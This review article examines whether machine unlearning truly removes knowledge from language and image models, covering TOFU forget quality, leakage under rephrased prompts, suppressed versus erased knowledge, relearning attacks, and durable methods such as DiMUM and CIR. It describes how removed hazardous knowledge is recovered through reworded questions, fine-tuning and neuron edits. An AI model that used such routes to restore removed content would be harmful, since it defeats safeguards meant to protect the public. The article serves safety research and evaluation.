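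Deliberate relearning requires good data as well as computing power. WMDP's texts and questions cost more than $200,000 to create, and O'Brien and colleagues expect a truly dangerous dataset to be harder to assemble. They also concede that someone who can run 100 steps of further training can probably run thousands.

### Comparison with unlearning after training

| Approach | Computation | Labels needed | Works on an existing model |
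|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning after training | A short round of fine-tuning | A forget set and usually a retain set | Yes |
| Filtering documents or tokens | A small fraction of training for the classifier, plus a full training run for each version | The whole training set, with few misses | No |
| SGTM | One training run, about 5% less efficient on general knowledge | Part of the training set | No |
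| GRAM | One training run, with up to 10% more active parameters in the layers that hold the modules | Part of the training set, sorted by subject | No |

For a developer about to train a new model, filtering is the best-tested option if the labels are good. SGTM and GRAM become more attractive when the classifier misses a lot of harmful data. GRAM is also more attractive when different users need different knowledge, because a developer could release an open model with the sensitive modules deleted and keep the full version for approved users.

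None of this helps with the copies of Stable Diffusion and Llama that people have already downloaded, or with harms that nobody thought to label before training. Someone who discovers a private photograph of herself in a finished model's training data has to rely on unlearning or retraining. The experiments with filtered tokens, SGTM and GRAM all used language models, so it isn't clear how well absorption would work for images, where one picture can teach a model about faces, clothing and nudity at once.

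## Testing whether the content is gone

Developers usually test unlearning by comparing the model with one retrained without the forget set, or by counting how often the model still answers a fixed set of questions correctly. A model can do well on either measure and still reveal the material when someone asks differently or trains the model a little further.

### How forget quality works

To compute TOFU's forget quality, Maini and colleagues compare the truth ratios of the unlearned and retrained models with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the two distributions:

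D = max over r of |F_unlearned(r) − F_retrained(r)|.

F(r) is the share of questions with a truth ratio of at most r. Forget quality is the p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as D if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Without any unlearning, forget quality on the 10% task was about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁹. Maini and colleagues chose ratios over plain probabilities because two models retrained with different random seeds can assign different probabilities to the same answer.

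The 1% task has only 40 questions, so D changes in steps of 1/40. A D of 5/40 gives a forget quality of 0.919, and even 12/40 gives 0.054, just above the usual threshold. Suppose that 30 of the ratios match the retrained model's exactly and the other ten haven't changed since before unlearning. D is then at most 10/40, so forget quality is at least 0.165 and the model passes, even though it retains a quarter of what it should have forgotten.

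The statistic is also computed from fixed questions and prepared answers, so it doesn't measure what the model writes when asked a question. Maini and colleagues themselves warn that unlearning may change a model's output only for questions worded in a particular way.

### High forget quality, high leakage

In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft tested how much this matters. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on TOFU's 200 fictional authors and applied six unlearning methods. Microsoft Research published a post on the study, *Forgotten, or just hidden?*, on 30 November 2026.

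Four of the six methods change the model's parameters: NPO, a simplified version called SimNPO, RMU, and AltPO, which also trains the model on plausible alternative answers. NPO, SimNPO and AltPO had a forget quality between 0.919 and 0.999 on all three TOFU tasks. The forget quality of the two methods that work through the prompt, without changing parameters, fell to 0.006 or less on the 10% task, so Gupta and colleagues left them out of the next stage.

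In that stage, another language model rewrote each of the 40 questions from the 1% task in eight styles and tried again when an attempt failed. A judge, also a language model, scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the correct answer it revealed. Any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

| Method | Forget quality | Average leakage | Lowest and highest leakage by style |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% | – |
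| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% | 47.5–87.5% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% | 50.0–85.0% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% | 45.0–90.0% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% | 70.0–95.0% |

Multiple-choice questions extracted the least content from all four models. WMDP uses the same format, so a low WMDP score may be weaker evidence of forgetting than it looks. Fairly direct questions, however, produced leaks about 80% of the time. The contrast with forget quality may therefore come more from reading what the model writes than from clever questioning.

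The leakage figures are probably too high, though. A person checked ten responses and found that the judge was wrong on three, including two incorrect answers it had counted as leaks. In one of those two, the model gave the wrong occupation for both of an author's parents, but the judge still scored the response 0.739.

The baseline is a bigger problem. Gupta and colleagues compare leakage with the model before unlearning, but a model retrained without the two forgotten authors would also get some answers right. Their main example of a leak is that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City, which a model could guess from his name. If the retrained model "leaked" 10% of the time, NPO would have removed about a fifth of the leakage that training caused, but if it leaked 60% of the time, NPO would have removed more than half.

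Translating the questions into seven other languages produced leaks in only 2.95% of 1,116 tests. That result isn't comparable with those in the table, because nobody reworked the translated questions after a failure and the researchers measured leaks by word overlap. Arabic, Hindi and Japanese produced no leaks, but this may be weak evidence of forgetting if the researchers compared the responses with answers written in English.

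RMU leaked the most in this study, but it did better in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025), which tested eight methods on WMDP. RMU and TAR held up well when the prompts changed, but ELM did not. RMU may have done better on WMDP because its designers built it to remove whole fields of knowledge like those in the benchmark.

Average scores also understate the risk, because someone looking for an answer needs only one approach that works. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) therefore scores each method by its worst result over a varied set of prompts. By that standard, every method in the table leaked hazardous knowledge at least 85% of the time.

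### Suppressed knowledge

A model can score low on tests of unlearned content long before it loses the knowledge. In *ShadowBench* (2026), a language model was trained to unlearn facts about Elon Musk, and the overlap between its answers and the correct wording collapsed after one epoch. But a measure of whether the model could still make the underlying associations stayed near 1.0 until unlearning had also damaged its general abilities.

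Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, of the Anthropic Fellows research programme, found something similar for cybersecurity, according to Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026). They examined 23 public versions of models that scored close to chance on WMDP's cybersecurity questions after unlearning, and compared the probabilities each model assigned to the text of the possible answers. In 14 of them, the correct answer was still the most probable for most of the questions that the original model had got right.

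Some of those rankings could come from clues such as answer length, which a model that had never learned the subject might also pick up. Shone and Dunlap also didn't test whether any of the models could help someone carry out an attack.

Their explanation of how the scores fell is more informative. With the methods that do best on the standard test, certain neurons become 20 to 100 times more active on cybersecurity text than before unlearning. The resulting noise disrupts the calculation of the answer but doesn't remove the knowledge. With gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR, the model seems to compute the answer in its middle layers and suppress it near the end. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that Shone and Dunlap partly restored the lost knowledge by changing a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons.

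A toy model shows why suppression is so easy to reverse. Suppose the model's score for a correct answer is

score = a × b,

where a is how strongly the middle layers compute the answer and b is how strongly the later layers pass it on. At first a = 5 and b = 1, so the score is 5. Unlearning can bring the score to zero by reducing either number to zero, and a test that looks only at answers can't tell which of the two has changed.

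Further training can reveal the difference. Raising b from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.5 to the score if a is still 5, but only 0.01 if a has fallen to 0.1. If the model also uses b for other tasks, ordinary training on those tasks can raise b and bring back the answer without any of the forgotten text.

Unlearning tends to change b because its objective requires only a different output, while the retain term penalises damage to computations that other knowledge depends on. *Bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* gives much the same account of real models, in which the structure behind a capability stays in place and a little fine-tuning is enough to reconnect it to the output.

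### Relearning in language models

Rathi and Radford cite seven studies from 2024 to 2026 to support the claim that current unlearning methods fail after just a few steps of fine-tuning aimed at undoing them. This failure is easy to demonstrate but harder to interpret, because training a model on forgotten material could teach it the material again.

Deeb and Roger designed a test in 2024 that avoids this problem. They split the facts the model was supposed to unlearn into two groups, chosen so that nobody could guess one group from the other. The tester retrains the model on the first group and asks it about the second. If its answers about the second group improve, that information must still have been in its parameters. The unlearning methods they tested left such information behind.

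They also warn that researchers may overestimate robustness if they test on facts that a model learned during separate fine-tuning. TOFU uses such facts, so methods may look more robust on its fictional authors than they would on knowledge from a model's original training.

Another test measures how much training a model needs to relearn the material. A model that has really lost it should need about as much as a model that never had it. In Shilov and colleagues' biology experiment, a model unlearned with RMU relearned the subject much faster than one trained on strictly filtered data.

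Multiple-choice scores can overstate how much knowledge a model recovers in relearning tests, as well as how much it forgot during unlearning. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* fine-tuned six unlearned models on school mathematics problems, which have nothing to do with weapons, and WMDP accuracy rose for five of them. For one of the five, MMLU accuracy also rose, so that model may simply have become more capable overall. When the researchers read the recovered answers, only 40–47% seemed genuine, and the rest were garbled or had contradictory reasoning.

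Distillation can make unlearning last. The developer trains a new model, starting from random parameters, to imitate the unlearned one. The new model learns the behaviour without inheriting the old model's hidden structure, and it resists relearning much better than the old model does. But this takes far more computation than ordinary unlearning, and the new model may also pick up whatever the old one still reveals.

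### The return of erased images

Image models have the same weakness. In *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that models that had unlearned an object or a style could often produce it again after further training on pictures that did not contain it.

One CIFAR-10 experiment used SalUn to remove one class at a time from a small diffusion model. After 20,000 steps of unlearning, a classifier recognised the removed class in none of the images generated for it. Further training on the retained pictures raised the share of recognised images to a peak of between 19% (airplanes) and 81% (cats). With similar pictures from outside the retained set, the peaks ranged from 4% to 69%.

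Yuan and colleagues blame the targets that these methods use, such as SalUn's noise prediction under a harmless prompt. When the unwanted picture has only a little noise on it, its content is still visible, so the prediction for an unrelated prompt makes little sense as a target. Training never converges, while the retain term keeps the parameters close to their original values. If someone then trains the model on ordinary pictures alone, the parameters return to those values.

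Their own method, called DiMUM, pairs the unwanted prompt with retained pictures and uses the ordinary diffusion loss:

L(θ) = β · E ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, c)‖² + L_retain(θ).

Here c is the prompt for the unwanted content, x_t is a noisy version of a retained picture, ε is the noise in it, and β sets the balance between the terms. To unlearn automobiles, for example, the model learns to draw birds when prompted for an automobile. Both terms have the same form as the normal training loss, so the model can reach a new stable state, and further training on ordinary pictures undoes less of the unlearning.

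After 20,000 steps of DiMUM, the removed class reappeared in 3% to 25% of images. After 40,000 steps, it reappeared in less than 6% of images, even for birds, cats and deer, the three classes that had reappeared most often.

Yuan and colleagues got similar results when they removed Van Gogh's style from a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table shows how often the style returned after further training on generated pictures in other styles. SHS, like SalUn, uses gradients to choose which parameters to change.

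| Method | After 1,000 unlearning steps | After 2,000 unlearning steps |
|---|---|---|
| Kumari and colleagues' method | 100% | 100% |
| ESD | 100% | 98% |
| SalUn | 78% | 39% |
| SHS | 60% | 35% |
| DiMUM | 17% | 2% |

With 5,000 steps, SalUn's rate fell to 9% and SHS's to 12%, while ESD's was still 91%. Published comparisons that stop each method early may therefore understate how robust SalUn can be.

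"Irreversible" is too strong a word for DiMUM, though. Yuan and colleagues assume an attacker who has no pictures of the erased content, but one who did could train the model on them directly. The experiments also covered objects and a painting style, not nudity.

Recognition rates need a baseline here too. In the LoReUn experiments, a classifier recognized a cat in 24.4% of the images that a model retrained without cats generated for the cat class. DiMUM's 25% rate for cats may therefore not be evidence that a lot of the forgotten material returned, although the two studies used different models.

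The 2025 evaluation framework by Liu, Zhou and colleagues scores forgetting, preservation of harmless content and robustness separately, and most image methods fell short on it. Reporting only a nudity count and an image quality score could leave problems with preservation and robustness undetected.

Erased content can return without anyone intending harm. People routinely fine-tune open image models on their own pictures, and the experiments by Yuan and colleagues suggest that this could weaken an erasure.

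### Hosted and published models

Suppression may still be good enough for a model that a company runs on its own servers. Users can send it prompts but can't change its parameters, so most relearning attacks are impossible. The company can also filter outputs and limit repeated attempts to elicit the suppressed content.

Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which could make it relearn the removed content. Li and colleagues suggest that the provider could apply unlearning after each round of fine-tuning, before serving the model. Unlearning would then need to last only until the provider next applies it.

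The argument depends on how well suppression withstands prompts, and the results from Gupta and colleagues are discouraging. With an average leakage rate of 73%, unlearning would not protect anything on its own. It could still be useful as one safeguard among several, since a person who gets past it also has to get past the filters. But it wouldn't satisfy someone who wants her data deleted because, as Bogen and colleagues point out, removing data and suppressing an output are different aims.

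Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, users can train the model for as long as they like, and the developer can't withdraw their copies. Unlearning is therefore most needed in the models where suppression is easiest to undo.

If an hour of fine-tuning on holiday photographs restored a published model's ability to generate images of nude people, a regulator applying the European ban would have to decide whether the fine-tuning counted as significant technical modification.

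### Methods guided by training data signals

None of the methods that use loss, memorisation or gradients to guide unlearning has clearly passed these tests. LoReUn was barely more robust than SalUn when Li, Shen and colleagues attacked it with altered prompts, and that attack involves no relearning. NPO, which weights each text by how far the model has forgotten it, leaked the least of the four methods that Gupta and colleagues tested, but it didn't leak much less than the original model.

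The Van Gogh style returned much less often after SalUn or SHS removed it than after ESD did. But it's hard to attribute this to their use of gradients to select parameters, because they also differ from ESD in other ways, and DiMUM did better than both without selecting parameters at all. A fairer test would compare SalUn with plain random labelling for the same number of steps.

Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, use activations and gradients more directly. For a single token, the gradient for a layer's parameters is the product of two lists of numbers:

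gradient = g · aᵀ,

where a holds the activations entering the layer and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. Much of both lists represents common features of language. CIR finds these common directions by principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the directions in which data varies most. It removes them from a and g before it calculates the update, so that unlearning changes mainly what is specific to the unwanted fact.

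CIR addresses a plausible cause of relearning. If unlearning mostly disrupts features that ordinary text also uses, ordinary training will repair them. Sondej and Yang report that CIR unlearns WMDP facts robustly with little damage to general performance. That makes it the most promising of the methods guided by signals from the training data, but the evidence comes from their own tests.

Labels have worked better when developers used them before or during training. Data filtering, SGTM and GRAM all resisted relearning better than unlearning after training did.

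The evidence is mixed on whether a signal measured on the training data could predict which content will come back. Gupta and colleagues compared leakage question by question and found almost no agreement between methods, with correlations from −0.02 to 0.29. If some facts were harder to forget regardless of method, the answers to the same questions should have leaked with each one. Errors by the judge would weaken the correlations, but probably not enough to hide a strong pattern.

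Results were more consistent for whole classes of images. When Yuan and colleagues trained the models further on the retained images, airplanes returned least, followed by automobiles, birds, deer and cats. This order was the same for SalUn and DiMUM, after both 10,000 and 20,000 steps of unlearning. Longer unlearning reduced the return of every class, so a developer who could predict the order could use more steps for the classes most likely to return.
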